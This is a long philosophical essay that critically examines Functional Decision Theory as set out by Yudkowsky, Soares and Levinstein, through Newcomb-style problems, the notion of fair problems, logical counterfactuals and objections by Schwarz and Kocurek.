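Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "a single compact decision criterion" recommends both one-boxing and smoking. Equation (4) does recommend both, but because they drew a different graph for each problem. This was sensible, since a predictor reasons about the agent and a lesion doesn't. Most readers will probably agree with where they put the arrows, but that agreement rests on the readers' own judgment about what depends on what, which FDT has no method for checking.

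With transparent boxes, the graph must also make Fiona's own observation depend on her output. She sees that box B is full, and she sets the variable for her output on seeing a full box. One-boxing is worth $990,000, plus at most $10 for the case in which the predictor errs and she finds box B empty. Two-boxing is worth $10,010, plus at most $990 for the cases in which box B is empty. She therefore takes only box B and leaves the $1,000 behind. To value two-boxing at about $11,000, she has to imagine that the full box she is looking at is probably empty.

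### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim of success to "fair" problems because no decision theory can do best on every problem. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. FDT agents would not get the money in either case, but we would learn little from that about how to make decisions.

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. The first mind reader's offer is unfair because it rewards people for how they decide, and the second because it rewards them for what they would do in a different problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor doesn't care why someone takes one box.

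This is their reply to a common defence of CDT, which is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. They agree that one can invent a problem to reward any theory, including "alphabetical decision theory", which always chooses the action that comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor rewards a predicted action, whatever reasoning leads to it. The reply is reasonable, although it won't persuade someone who thinks the rational action can be the one predictors punish.

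In another footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that their informal definition of a fair problem doesn't quite work. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl and Eve might win. The problem seems to meet the definition, because the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider it intuitively unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a matching game against a copy of Carl. However, they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

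So when they write that they know of no fair dilemma that FDT systematically loses, they mean that they have not found one that also seems fair to them. They openly say that they have been unable to construct "an intuitively fair dilemma" in which FDT loses, and they make the larger claim depend on whether someone can formalise fairness. But they favoured FDT and also judged which problems counted as fair.

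The requirement of accurate beliefs causes another difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares compare only agents whose models accurately describe their situation, and Fiona's model includes her dependency graph. If a critic found a fair problem in which Fiona did badly, a defender could reply that her graph was wrong. Without a theory of what makes a dependency graph accurate, the argument would be hard to settle. Defining an accurate graph as one whose users do well would build the success of FDT agents into the choice of graph, so their success would no longer be independent evidence for FDT.

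### "Technical rather than philosophical"

Yudkowsky and Soares explain that FDT needs logical counterfactuals, then write that "the difficulty here is technical rather than philosophical". They presumably mean that these counterfactuals make sense and that only a way to calculate with them is missing. They support this with an argument from human reasoning and an argument that FDT needs only a few such counterfactuals. Two comparisons with CDT elsewhere in the paper might also seem to support it.

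The argument from human reasoning is that mathematicians comfortably consider claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either this claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. But a mathematician who considers this claim doesn't know whether the conjecture is false, and she is asking what else is true if it is. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves insist, when they criticise EDT, that this question differs from a counterfactual one. In their example, an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she picked up the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had picked up the $1 instead of the $100, she would simply have been poorer.

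Reasoning about an unproved conjecture uses suppositions of the first kind, but FDT needs suppositions of the second kind. Mathematicians' skill at such reasoning therefore supports the evidential version of FDT, which the paper sets aside, more than it supports equation (4). Mathematicians also often suppose something false, but they do so to refute it by deriving a contradiction, whereas Fiona needs a false supposition that keeps giving her sensible answers.

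The comparison with Fermat's Last Theorem is more helpful because that theorem has been known to be true since the 1990s. Even so, it seems right that if it were false, there would be an elliptic curve with very unusual properties, since mathematicians used this connection in the proof. Like Soares and Fallenstein's example about P and NP, this suggests that some logical counterfactuals are more sensible than others, but it doesn't provide a way to tell which ones.

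Yudkowsky and Soares add that people can often tell when someone is predicting them, and can think about how their actions bear on the prediction. The human brain must therefore have reasonable heuristics for this, which is some evidence that a method exists. However, people's heuristics disagree about Newcomb's problem. Carl says that if he had taken only box B, he would have left with nothing, while Fiona thinks that someone who takes one box will probably find a million dollars in it. Many philosophers side with Carl, and no calculation can settle the disagreement until we know which kind of counterfactual is relevant, which seems to be a philosophical question.

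They also argue that FDT agents don't have to evaluate every logical counterfactual, only questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the FDT algorithm had a different output, which "may be easier". It certainly is easier with exact copies. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, Fiona can rely on the rule that all copies of a function change together, so she never has to ask what would happen to the Riemann hypothesis.

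But the smaller set of questions still includes the hard ones about predictors who are reliable without running a copy of the agent. The set is also larger than it looks, because an FDT agent needs to know what would stay the same as well as what would change.

Carl, who follows CDT, also imagines impossible things. Suppose he meets a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. When he says he would have left with nothing if he had taken one box, he is imagining that a perfect predictor made a mistake. And if the world is deterministic, he could not have acted differently, given the past and the laws of physics. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the hypotheticals of CDT and FDT both "contain impossibilities". They argue that any principled objection to saying that Fiona, who follows FDT, controls her function's output also applies to saying that Carl controls his own act.

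They use this argument to answer the charge that FDT agents are deluded about what they can control, and it is a good answer. It does much less to show that the missing theory is a technical matter. Carl's scenario conflicts with the past, the laws of physics or the description of the predictor, but not with logic. We can consistently describe a world that is like ours until a neuron misfires in Carl's brain and he leaves box A on the table. Lewis's account of counterfactuals therefore covers Carl's scenario, but not Fiona's.

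The second comparison is that CDT also needs someone to provide a graph. In the footnote about the evidential version, Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT receives its dependency structure "in the same way" that CDT receives its causal structure. This is correct about the equations, since the formulas for CDT and FDT are almost identical. The obvious difference is which variable the agent sets.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that Pearl has given "a compelling philosophical account" of how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but that nobody has done this for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They don't know how to construct an accurate dependency graph, "nor even whether it can be done in a satisfactory manner within Pearl's framework".

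This brief concession greatly weakens the comparison. We can find out whether a switch controls a lamp by flipping the switch. Even when we can't test a causal arrow, we usually know what experiment would test it. No experiment could test an arrow that leads out of a decision function, because nobody can make the function give a different output for the same input. Observing how the predictor treats people who use other functions might make the arrow seem plausible. But we would still need a reason to move from "she predicts other functions correctly" to "she would have predicted a different output of this one", and the missing theory would have to provide it.

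Logical facts also lack an obvious direction. Causes normally come before their effects, which helps us decide which way a causal arrow points. But 6288 + 1048 = 7336 and 7336 − 1048 = 6288 imply each other, and neither comes first. If we suppose that one of them were false, it is unclear whether the other should be false too. This is a problem for using Pearl's method, which only works once the arrows have directions.

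CDT has difficulties of its own. The same data often fit several causal graphs, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that philosophers have long debated how a causal intervention should work. These difficulties hardly matter in Newcomb's problem, because Carl's graph only needs to show that today's choice doesn't cause yesterday's prediction, and nearly everyone accepts that. But people disagree about whether the prediction depends on the choice in some other way, and Fiona's graph has to include an answer.

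Other parts of the paper also conflict with the word "technical". Yudkowsky and Soares describe the foundations of equation (4) as *philosophically* shakier than those of CDT. In the conclusion, they list "new practical and philosophical questions" that FDT raises, starting with how to discover subjunctive dependencies. Soares and Fallenstein had written that it was unclear whether questions about breaking the laws of logic were meaningful. The sentence is defensible if "technical" means only that the problem isn't a decisive objection to FDT, but the paper contradicts it if the word means that the philosophical work is finished.

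### Levinstein and Soares on the classic problems

Soares also presented FDT to philosophers in a shorter paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, written with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. They discussed a draft at a workshop in Seattle in May 2017, five months before the longer paper appeared, and the journal version followed in 2020.

In the abstract of the workshop draft, Levinstein and Soares write that nobody can fully specify FDT without a theory of logical counterfactuals and of how similar two algorithms are. They add that this theory is "not necessary for considering classic decision theory problems". The abstract of their anonymised draft contains the same admission. A philosopher could therefore learn that FDT was incomplete from either draft's abstract, but not from the longer paper's.

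In the main text, Yudkowsky and Soares raise the worry that FDT needs counterfactuals with logically impossible premises and reply, "This worry is correct." They write that FDT can succeed only if someone works out a fuller theory of these counterfactuals or finds another way to specify FDT. They also ask for a theory of functional similarity, which would cover a predictor who runs "a decent but imperfect approximation" of the agent.

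They go ahead without these theories because they think it is clear what depends on the agent's decision function in every problem they discuss. The principle they rely on most is that all instances of the same function change together. That principle works well for the problem in the title. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. He values his life at $1,000 and will survive only if he and Death are in different cities. Death chose his city yesterday, after perfectly predicting what the man would do.

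A CDT agent in this position is unstable. If he expects to stay, he thinks fleeing would save him, and if he expects to flee, he thinks staying would save him. On a leading account by the philosopher James Joyce, he ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay and is permitted to do either. He may therefore pay $1 to die in Aleppo. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be wherever his decision function sends him. Since he will die either way, he stays and saves the dollar.

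Levinstein and Soares then add the option of climbing Mount Olympus for $1,001. Anyone who dies there gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501, so dying on Olympus is worth $500 overall. Dying in either city is worth nothing, and surviving on Olympus is worth −$1. Wherever Death is, a CDT agent would do better in Damascus or Aleppo than on Olympus, so he rules out the climb and dies in one of the cities. The FDT agent compares dying in Damascus, in Aleppo and on Olympus, so he climbs. In both versions, Death is a perfect predictor who in effect has a copy of the agent in his mind, so FDT needs only the principle about copies.

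The principle is not enough for Newcomb's problem. Levinstein and Soares infer from the predictor's 99% accuracy that she must "run an algorithm that is very highly correlated with the agent's algorithm", and conclude that the probability of a full box depends on the output of the agent's function. But a predictor could be just as accurate by relying on people's education or genes. Even if the algorithms are highly correlated, that doesn't establish dependence, which FDT is supposed to distinguish from correlation. To show that d exceeds 0.001, Levinstein and Soares need to assume that the predictor's procedure would have produced a different forecast if the agent's function had a different output. Whether it would have is a question for the theory of functional similarity, which they leave to future work.

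Their claim that the dependencies are clear also conflicts with what they write about another well-known case, the philosopher Andy Egan's Psychopath Button. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Levinstein and Soares write that it is "less clear how we should model this case" for FDT and that there are "a variety of options".

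The 2017 paper's preferred model treats being a psychopath as a matter of how one would act in various circumstances. The agent's decision function determines how she would act, so the graph has an arrow from the function to whether she is a psychopath. If she pressed the button, she would be one, so she refrains. A footnote mentions another model, without that arrow, in which being a psychopath influences what she does. In that model, pressing the button could be the better choice if she thinks it sufficiently unlikely that she is a psychopath.

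Part of the problem is that the story doesn't explain what makes someone a psychopath, and we can't expect a theory of counterfactuals to provide that explanation. This omission matters less for CDT. Pressing the button now can't cause the agent to have been a psychopath all along, so a CDT agent treats her condition as fixed. An FDT agent has to know whether her condition depends on her decision function before she can evaluate pressing the button.

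Levinstein and Soares describe their last case, Murder Lesion, as an alleged counterexample to FDT. They argue that FDT gets the case right once its details are "correctly spelled out". A citizen is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% would shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% would shoot, and they always hit. Hitting the despot is worth 10, missing him −30, and not shooting 0.

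If the probability of having the lesion stays at 20% whatever the citizen decides, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so it is better than not shooting. But two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion. If she uses that figure instead, shooting is worth about −17. An FDT agent can't tell whether to use 20%, two-thirds or something in between unless she knows how her decision function is related to the lesion.

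Levinstein and Soares could reply that every decision puzzle needs some stipulations. Philosophers routinely stipulate what causes what in a puzzle, and nobody thinks this makes CDT useless. If they also stipulate what depends on the agent's decision function, FDT gives a clear recommendation, and people can argue about whether it is a good one. This seems a legitimate way to study FDT's verdicts, but it doesn't help an agent who faces a real decision and has to work out the dependencies herself.

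## What the authors said in public after 2017

Outside the two papers, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have written little about how settled they consider FDT. Much of what they did write dates from 2017 or is hard to date. They are very confident about FDT's verdicts and fairly confident about its criterion. They do not claim that the theory is complete, and they acknowledge that its logical counterfactuals are undefined more often than one would expect from the charge that they oversold it, though several times only in a footnote.

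### Two announcements

In *New paper*, a blog post of 18 March 2017 about *Cheating Death in Damascus*, MIRI called FDT its "proposal for a general-purpose decision theory" and said that FDT outperforms all earlier theories in every case the paper considers.

This overstates FDT's success. In XOR blackmail, one of the cases in the paper, an agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumor is true sends her a letter only if there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent who receives it pays, because paying would be evidence that there are no termites. An FDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites, but a CDT agent also refuses and does equally well. Levinstein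 and Soares also write that EDT gets Death in Damascus right. Their paper supports the weaker claim that each of the older theories fails in at least one case and FDT, on their reading of the cases, does not.

MIRI announced the longer paper on 22 October 2017. In that post, MIRI's *New paper*, it described FDT as "an elegant alternative to both traditional theories", with a simpler rule and a more satisfying philosophical account of rational choice. That is a claim about the criterion. Both posts refer to the authors in the third person, so they are evidence of how MIRI advertised FDT, and only indirectly of what the authors thought. (Soares was MIRI's executive director at the time.)

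The October post also makes the theory look easier to apply than it is. In MIRI's explanation of why Fiona takes one box, she reasons that the predictor is "somehow computing the same decision function". In XOR blackmail, she infers from the predictor's reliability that he *must* be computing that function. Reliability alone doesn't show this, and the assumption treats every reliable predictor as an exact copy of the agent, which is the easiest case for FDT.

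MIRI is much more candid in the post's last footnote, where it writes that counterpossible reasoning is poorly understood in theory, though it seems feasible in practice, and that the problem of how to represent it formally "remains unsolved". According to another footnote, the paper was much longer before several rounds of feedback from philosophers. The discarded material included a discussion of proof-based decision theory, the approach behind Soares and Fallenstein's proof-searching agent. This cut may have been sensible in a paper for philosophers, but spurious proofs are the clearest illustration of how a false supposition can mislead an agent.

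### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

On 7 April 2017, MIRI published *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an edited email exchange in which Soares defends FDT to an anonymous acquaintance who favours mainstream game theory. The acquaintance suspected that many problems involving perfect predictors are self-contradictory, and that it therefore doesn't matter what a theory recommends in them.

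Soares agreed that the contradictions exist but thought them harmless. He argued that deterministic agents have to consider impossible scenarios in ordinary choices as well as in Newcomb's problem, so nobody can fault a theory merely because its followers do so.

Soares went further and argued that an agent decides by comparing actions and outputting the best one, which makes it contradictory for her to output a worse one. He compared this to writing tax software. The programmer sets things up so that the only way electricity can flow through the transistors without contradiction is one that completes the tax return. On this view, the purpose of running a decision theory on hardware is to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely.

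Soares's main example is a version of the cosmic-ray case in which the problem description includes the claim that the agent takes the $100 if and only if a ray has struck her brain. An EDT agent believes this, takes the $1 to avoid the hospital bill, and so makes the claim true. CDT and FDT agents take the $100 without being struck by a ray. This makes the claim false, so nobody could have put them in the situation described. Soares counts this in favour of CDT and FDT, because agents who follow them make a bad situation inconsistent.

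XOR blackmail works similarly, but the agent has to choose between two sets of consistent worlds. If she would pay, the letter arrives only when the house has no termites, and if she would refuse, it arrives only when the house has them. If the chance of termites is 10%, paying costs her 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900 on average, while refusing costs her $100,000. Refusing is cheaper unless termites are certain.

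The acquaintance objected that once the letter has arrived, it seems the homeowner should pay, because if she pays, there cannot be termites, or the letter would be false. Soares replied that she should not treat the letter as settling which world she is in. To decide whether to write to the owner of a termite-free house, the predictor has to imagine her reading the letter there. If she would refuse to pay, that scenario contradicts itself, so he sends the letter only if there are termites. In Soares's words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked".

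This is a good reply to someone who thinks that FDT agents must be confused because they consider impossibilities, but it doesn't remove the need for a logical counterfactual. Every decision makes the rejected options inconsistent, whether they are good or bad. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent who takes the $5 because of a spurious proof makes the outcome in which she gets $10 inconsistent. To rule out the bad outcomes and keep the good one, an agent must first rank them, which requires knowing what would happen in scenarios that contain a contradiction.

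The disagreement about the letter shows the same thing. When Soares imagines the agent paying, he keeps the chance of termites fixed and changes when the letter arrives, while his acquaintance keeps the letter fixed and changes whether there are termites. Soares is surely right that paying a blackmailer doesn't get rid of termites. But he knows this because he already knows what termites depend on, which in effect means he has already drawn the dependency graph. He couldn't have learned it from a test of consistency.

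Soares seems to recognise this. He tells the acquaintance that the question is "which impossibilities are the right ones to imagine", and that CDT picks the wrong ones. He also writes that nobody yet knows how to handle the wider class of dependencies in general, though researchers can in many simple cases. So he defends the theory's verdicts and its criterion, but doesn't claim that the theory is complete.

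In a footnote near the end, he describes a practical consequence of the gap. MIRI had a formal method by which agents who predict each other can reach stable beliefs. It relied on reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. The paper on this method used CDT instead of FDT, partly to fight "one battle at a time" and partly because there was a generic algorithm for CDT's kind of reasoning but not for logical counterfactuals.

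Soares also acknowledged in the exchange that he regards CDT as internally consistent, and that he thinks no argument could make a true CDT agent want to follow another theory in problems that began in her past. The case for FDT therefore has to appeal to people who are still unsure which theory is right, and to their intuitions about which actions are good. Soares himself was not unsure, and said he had committed to acting as FDT recommends in all future decision problems and had made stronger commitments about problems that began in his past.

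### A cookie or a bonk on the head

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *Can you control the past?*, an essay on decision theory. Soares then returned to the subject in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, where he discusses a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A selfish driver finds a traveller dying in the desert. He can tell what she will do, and he will take her to the city only if she will pay him $10,000 when they arrive. She now stands at a cash machine in the city and must decide whether to pay. FDT agents pay, while CDT and EDT agents keep the money because they are already safe. Drivers who predict this accurately therefore leave CDT and EDT agents in the desert.

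Soares denies critics' claim that the FDT agent is giving up a guaranteed $10,000. He argues that if the driver predicted her accurately, being in the city without paying is not a real possibility. When she imagines keeping the money, she should imagine herself dead in the desert, even though she remembers the drive to the city.

Soares illustrates the point with a smaller problem. Someone offers an agent a choice between a cookie and a bonk on the head, and tells her that she will pick the bonk. Taking the cookie would make that description false. Soares says we can't assume she would then have a cookie, because the problem doesn't specify what happens if she contradicts the description, and she can't decide until someone specifies it. She should contradict the description if that would get her two cookies, and take the bonk if contradicting it would mean dying in the desert.

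This example shows the limits of the argument about inconsistency. In both versions, the agent would cause the same contradiction by reaching for the cookie. Her best choice differs because the stipulated result differs, and that stipulation is a logical counterfactual. Soares writes in the same notes that "the whole question at hand is how to evaluate the counterfactuals". At the cash machine, as he describes it, the traveller's choice follows from what she assumes would happen if she didn't pay. CDT tells her to assume that she lives, and his own theory tells her to assume that she dies.

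Soares's reason for preferring his assumption is that nobody can find a traveller whom the driver predicted accurately, took to the city, and then failed to collect from. This is true, but it can't be his whole reason. If the predictor in XOR blackmail is accurate, nobody can find an agent who gets the letter, refuses to pay, and has no termites either, yet Soares doesn't conclude that refusing causes termites. He could answer that we should count everyone who faces the problem, including those who get no letter. Those who would refuse then have termites no more often than those who would pay. But if we count everyone in the smoking lesion problem, smokers die more often, and FDT still recommends smoking. To distinguish that case from the traveller's, he again needs to know what depends on the agent's decision.

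Soares also tries to deal with imperfect predictors by dividing the problem into cases where the predictor reasons correctly about the agent and cases where it makes a mistake. He says he has a proof, which he has not had a computer check, that anyone who disagrees with his theory must disagree about the first kind of case. If the predictor reasons correctly 95% of the time and otherwise in effect tosses a coin, it is right 97.5% of the time. In Newcomb's problem, d, the difference that the agent's output makes to the probability of a full box, would then be 0.95.

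But d can't be calculated from the predictor's accuracy, since a predictor who relies on genes could be just as accurate with d at zero. Carlsmith raised a related doubt, suggesting that what matters is whether the prediction was sensitive to the agent's choice, since a prediction can be correct by luck. Soares replied that he preferred to think about it this way, and agreed that a given accuracy won't always be equivalent to a mixture of perfect reasoning and something else. A prediction is sensitive to a choice if it would have been different had the choice been different, so the definition of sensitivity depends on the undefined counterfactual.

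By 2022, Soares was using "logical decision theory" as a name for whatever fully specified theory of this kind turns out to be correct. FDT was his current formulation of it. He listed an account of logical counterfactuals among the missing pieces, but he remained confident in FDT's verdicts. In Newcomb's problem with the standard prizes, he said he would take one box from any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time, as long as the prediction is sensitive to what he will do.

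### Yudkowsky's introduction for philosophers

The fullest statement from Yudkowsky's side is *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an unfinished draft from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that he helped to found. The copy on the AI Alignment Forum lists him first among its editors and gives 22 August 2022 as its last update. But he may have written most of it before the 2017 paper appeared, so we can't tell from it whether he became more or less confident afterwards.

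Here "logical decision theory" means a family of theories. Yudkowsky writes that none of them is clearly ahead of the others in every respect, though their supporters consider all of them better than CDT. The principle they share is that one should choose as if controlling the logical output of one's decision algorithm. He gives this formula for FDT:

Q(s) = π(s), where π is the policy that maximises the sum, over all outcomes o, of U(o) × P( "Q = π" ▷ o )

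Q is the agent's algorithm, s is what she observes, and U(o) is the value of an outcome. A policy π assigns an action to every possible observation. The symbol ▷ stands for the logical counterfactual, so the last term is the probability that o would happen if the algorithm's output were π. Equation (4) of the 2017 paper represents this counterfactual with a graph. The formula here includes the undefined operation explicitly, and Yudkowsky immediately writes that FDT is "not fully formalized" because work on an exact algorithm for ▷ is still in progress.

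Yudkowsky adds that FDT is at least no more informal than CDT as many philosophers discuss it, since they often treat causal counterfactuals as self-evident. If it seems obvious how the universe would have looked had the algorithm output "two-box", then FDT gives a clear answer relative to that intuition. This comparison is more careful than those in the 2017 paper, because it concerns only an informal version of CDT and makes FDT's answer depend on the reader's intuition. He notes in the same draft that Pearl and others have formalised causal counterfactuals further.

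Yudkowsky then describes two partial ways to calculate ▷. One is a proof-based method, which he says has "weird edge cases" and captures the intended idea only some of the time. The other is timeless decision theory, his forerunner of FDT, which adds logical facts to a causal diagram. He claims that it formalises all the familiar dilemmas as well as CDT did. But he writes that there is no general algorithm for building such diagrams, and that it isn't clear whether they can represent anything more complicated than the exact same algorithm running in two places.

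These two statements are consistent only if the person who poses a dilemma also stipulates that the predictor runs the agent's exact algorithm. But the draft's opening example is an election, where a voter's fellow citizens are not exact copies of her. One candidate, Kang, has 50,220 votes, and the other, Kodos, has 50,833. According to CDT, an extra vote for Kang only raises the total to 50,221. Someone who chooses the output of an algorithm, however, may be choosing for many people at once, and Kang would win with 614 more votes. To know whether voting is worthwhile, the voter would need to know how many of the people who stayed at home would have voted if her algorithm had output "vote", and Yudkowsky's draft gives her no way to work that out.

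### Why MIRI studied decision theory

MIRI's staff have said that they studied decision theory because counterfactuals, coordination between agents and choosing without updating on observations seemed confusing. They took this confusion as a sign of gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. They said they were not trying to make sure that advanced AI systems would follow a decision theory.

They drew an analogy with probability theory. An engineer might build a machine that reasons well about probabilities by trial and error, without knowing the theory, as evolution did with humans. But she would have little idea in advance which designs were promising, or why a particular one failed. Soares made a similar comparison with gravity. Rocket builders have a much easier time if they already understand gravitation, even though working out the inverse square law looks nothing like building a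 rocket.

If MIRI wanted to understand counterfactuals, it had no reason to hide that it lacked a theory of them, because that lack was a reason to do the research. This explanation also fits the two 2015 papers well, but it fits less well with the 2017 announcements, in which MIRI presented FDT as a superior replacement for CDT and EDT.

In the April 2017 exchange, Soares considered the possibility that humans are unable to follow the correct decision theory in every case. He doubted this, but wrote in a footnote that the theory would be useful in practice even then, since "we could still build AI systems to follow the normatively correct theory".

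## Wolfgang Schwarz's referee report and Alexander Kocurek's answer

Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper to a philosophy journal. Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory and favours CDT, was one of the referees. He recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round of revisions and the editors rejected it. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his objections to papers he referees, but he published these in December 2018 in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

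He thought the paper made a significant point and could probably have been published after a few more rounds of review. He blamed its rejection on a presentation that was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be", and denied that the editors had turned it down because its authors were outsiders.

### Presentation and verdicts

Schwarz's longest complaint about presentation is that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between what would happen if the agent performed an act and what would happen if FDT recommended it. Suppose an agent sees that the large box in Newcomb's problem is empty. If she took only that box, then by the normal rules of English she would get an empty box, but Yudkowsky and Soares often write as though she would get a million dollars.

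In blackmail cases the two questions clearly have different answers. In FDT, avoiding blackmail counts as a benefit of refusing, but someone who isn't blackmailed has nothing to refuse. Schwarz advised the authors to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to suppose only that FDT has a different output.

Schwarz also complained that the paper ignored two similar theories, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and misdescribed CDT. (The public version of May 2018 does list Gauthier among the forerunners.) According to the paper, CDT agents imagine impossible things too, because they imagine a different act while the decision function's output stays the same. "Who says that?", Schwarz asks. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function outputs one-boxing as well. Nothing in that scenario is impossible,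 provided that she could have had a different decision function.

Schwarz separately disputes FDT's verdicts. He thinks that someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, should obviously pay, and he calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane". He also applied the word to cooperating with a twin and later took that back, though he still thinks one should defect. He admits that his disagreement with the verdicts isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

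Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents do better than CDT agents. He grants that FDT agents are blackmailed less often, but argues that CDT agents lose less once they are being blackmailed. He adds that an engineer who wanted an agent to resist blackmail could build one that follows CDT and is too proud to pay.

### If anything follows

Schwarz's objections to the counterfactual begin with how mathematicians reason. Mathematicians seem willing to say "if A were true, B would be true" whenever they can derive B from A. For example, to prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a larger prime. She accepts each step, including the final contradiction, as something that would be true if there were a largest prime.

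Schwarz writes that FDT is "doomed" if its supposition works like this, because a mathematical falsehood implies everything. It would follow that the second box is both empty and full, and that it contains a round square.

Kocurek replies that philosophers have several accounts of counterpossibles on which an impossible supposition doesn't imply everything. Some extend Lewis's ordering of possible worlds to include impossible ones. The nearest world in which the function outputs "two-box" might then be one where the rest of arithmetic is normal and there are no round squares. Others include necessary truths in causal diagrams, much as FDT's dependency graph does. Kocurek's own work treats impossible suppositions as changes in what our words mean.

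This shows that FDT isn't doomed, but it doesn't specify the counterfactuals an FDT agent needs. Each of these accounts requires something more, such as a measure of nearness or a graph, before it implies anything about the box. Kocurek doubts that a single ordering or graph works in every case, and suggests developing them for particular applications.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay that quotes Schwarz's objection, tries to use the collapse. The supposition that FDT recommends a given option makes everything provable only if that supposition is false. An agent could therefore rule out any option for which she can prove from the supposition that 0 = 1. The remaining option is the one FDT recommends.

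The essay calls this speculative and says it probably won't work. One problem is that any choice would pass the test. If the agent's function outputs "two-box", then supposing that it outputs "one-box" leads to a contradiction, so two-boxing passes. So the test can show what a finished decision function outputs, but it can't help anyone decide what the function *should* output.

### Beliefs that no longer add up

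FDT calculates an expected value using the agent's beliefs, revised to fit the supposition. Schwarz next argues that these revised beliefs can't obey the laws of probability. Let P* be the agent's revised beliefs when her function f in fact outputs "one-box" and she supposes that it outputs "two-box".

1. She is certain of what she supposes, so P*(f outputs "two-box") = 1.
2. She is still certain of the axioms of arithmetic. If she weren't, she might doubt that 0 and 1 are different numbers, and then she could not compare payoffs.
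3. The axioms imply that f does not output "two-box". A statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so P*(f does not output "two-box") = 1.
4. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. These add up to 2.

The philosopher William MacAskill pointed to an argument of this kind in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), and Abram Demski of MIRI answered it by appealing to logical induction.

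The argument is valid, but it counts against the undefined "true" operation more than against the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares ended up with. That formula uses Pearl's operation, which always produces a proper probability distribution over the variables in the graph. Fiona's graph for Newcomb's problem has a variable for her function's output but none for the axioms that determine it, so step 3 does not apply. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't require complete certainty about arithmetic. They write that an agent's model should "hopefully" put most of its probability on 7336 as the value of 6288 + 1048. Fiona's beliefs stay coherent because her model leaves out most of the logic, which whoever drew the graph had to think about for her.

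Yudkowsky and Soares also claim support from a representation theorem in James Joyce's 1999 book on CDT. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as though she were maximising expected value. Joyce's theorem covers both CDT and EDT, and leaves open how an agent should form beliefs about what would happen if she took a given action. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT differs from CDT only in how it forms these beliefs, and that the theorem therefore applies to FDT as well.

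Schwarz thinks FDT violates two of the theorem's assumptions: that the revised beliefs are coherent, and that someone who supposes an act is then certain that she performs it. In the blackmail case, if FDT recommended refusing, there would probably be no blackmail and so no refusal.

A defender might answer this last point by having the agent choose policies, such as "refuse if anyone blackmails me", which she can have even if nobody ever blackmails her. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to formalise FDT with policies, but someone would still have to prove the representation theorem for that version. FDT could do without such a theorem, which Schwarz himself calls optional, but Yudkowsky and Soares claimed to have one.

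### Whose "not"?

Kocurek answers the probability objection by distinguishing what the agent means by logical words from what the theorist describing her means by them. His example is an intuitionist, a logician who doesn't accept "A or not A" for every sentence A because she wants a proof of one or the other. A theorist who uses ordinary logic can hold that A is either true or not true and still report that the intuitionist gives "A or not A" a probability below 1, because the two mean different things by "or" and "not".

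Kocurek therefore uses two sets of symbols. He writes ¬ for the agent's "not" and ∧ for her "and", while − and ∩ are the theorist's. The laws of probability apply to the theorist's symbols. If P* represents the beliefs of an agent who supposes an outright contradiction, we can have

P*(A ∧ ¬A) = 1 and P*(A ∩ −A) = 0.

Schwarz's proof then fails at step 4. The agent can be certain both of "f outputs two-box" and of what she expresses with "f does not output two-box". The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because her "not" may mean something different within the supposition. The theorist's negation must have probability 0, and the agent's axioms don't imply that.

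This seems to answer the charge of incoherence, but it does much less to tell the agent what to believe about the box. On Kocurek's approach, she considers pairs, each made up of a way the world might be and a way of interpreting her words. She checks whether box B is empty in the pairs that make "f outputs two-box" true. It will be empty in some and full in others, and she can distribute her probability over them in many coherent ways. FDT needs her to favour the pairs with an empty box, but reinterpreting "f" gives her no reason to do that, because changing what a word means doesn't change what is in the box.

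Even simple sums have too many interpretations. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several ways to understand the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The "+" might stand for an operation that differs from addition only for these two numbers, in which case 1 + 6288 + 1047 is still 7336. The numeral "1048" might refer to a different number, or everything to the right of the equals sign might be in base 16.

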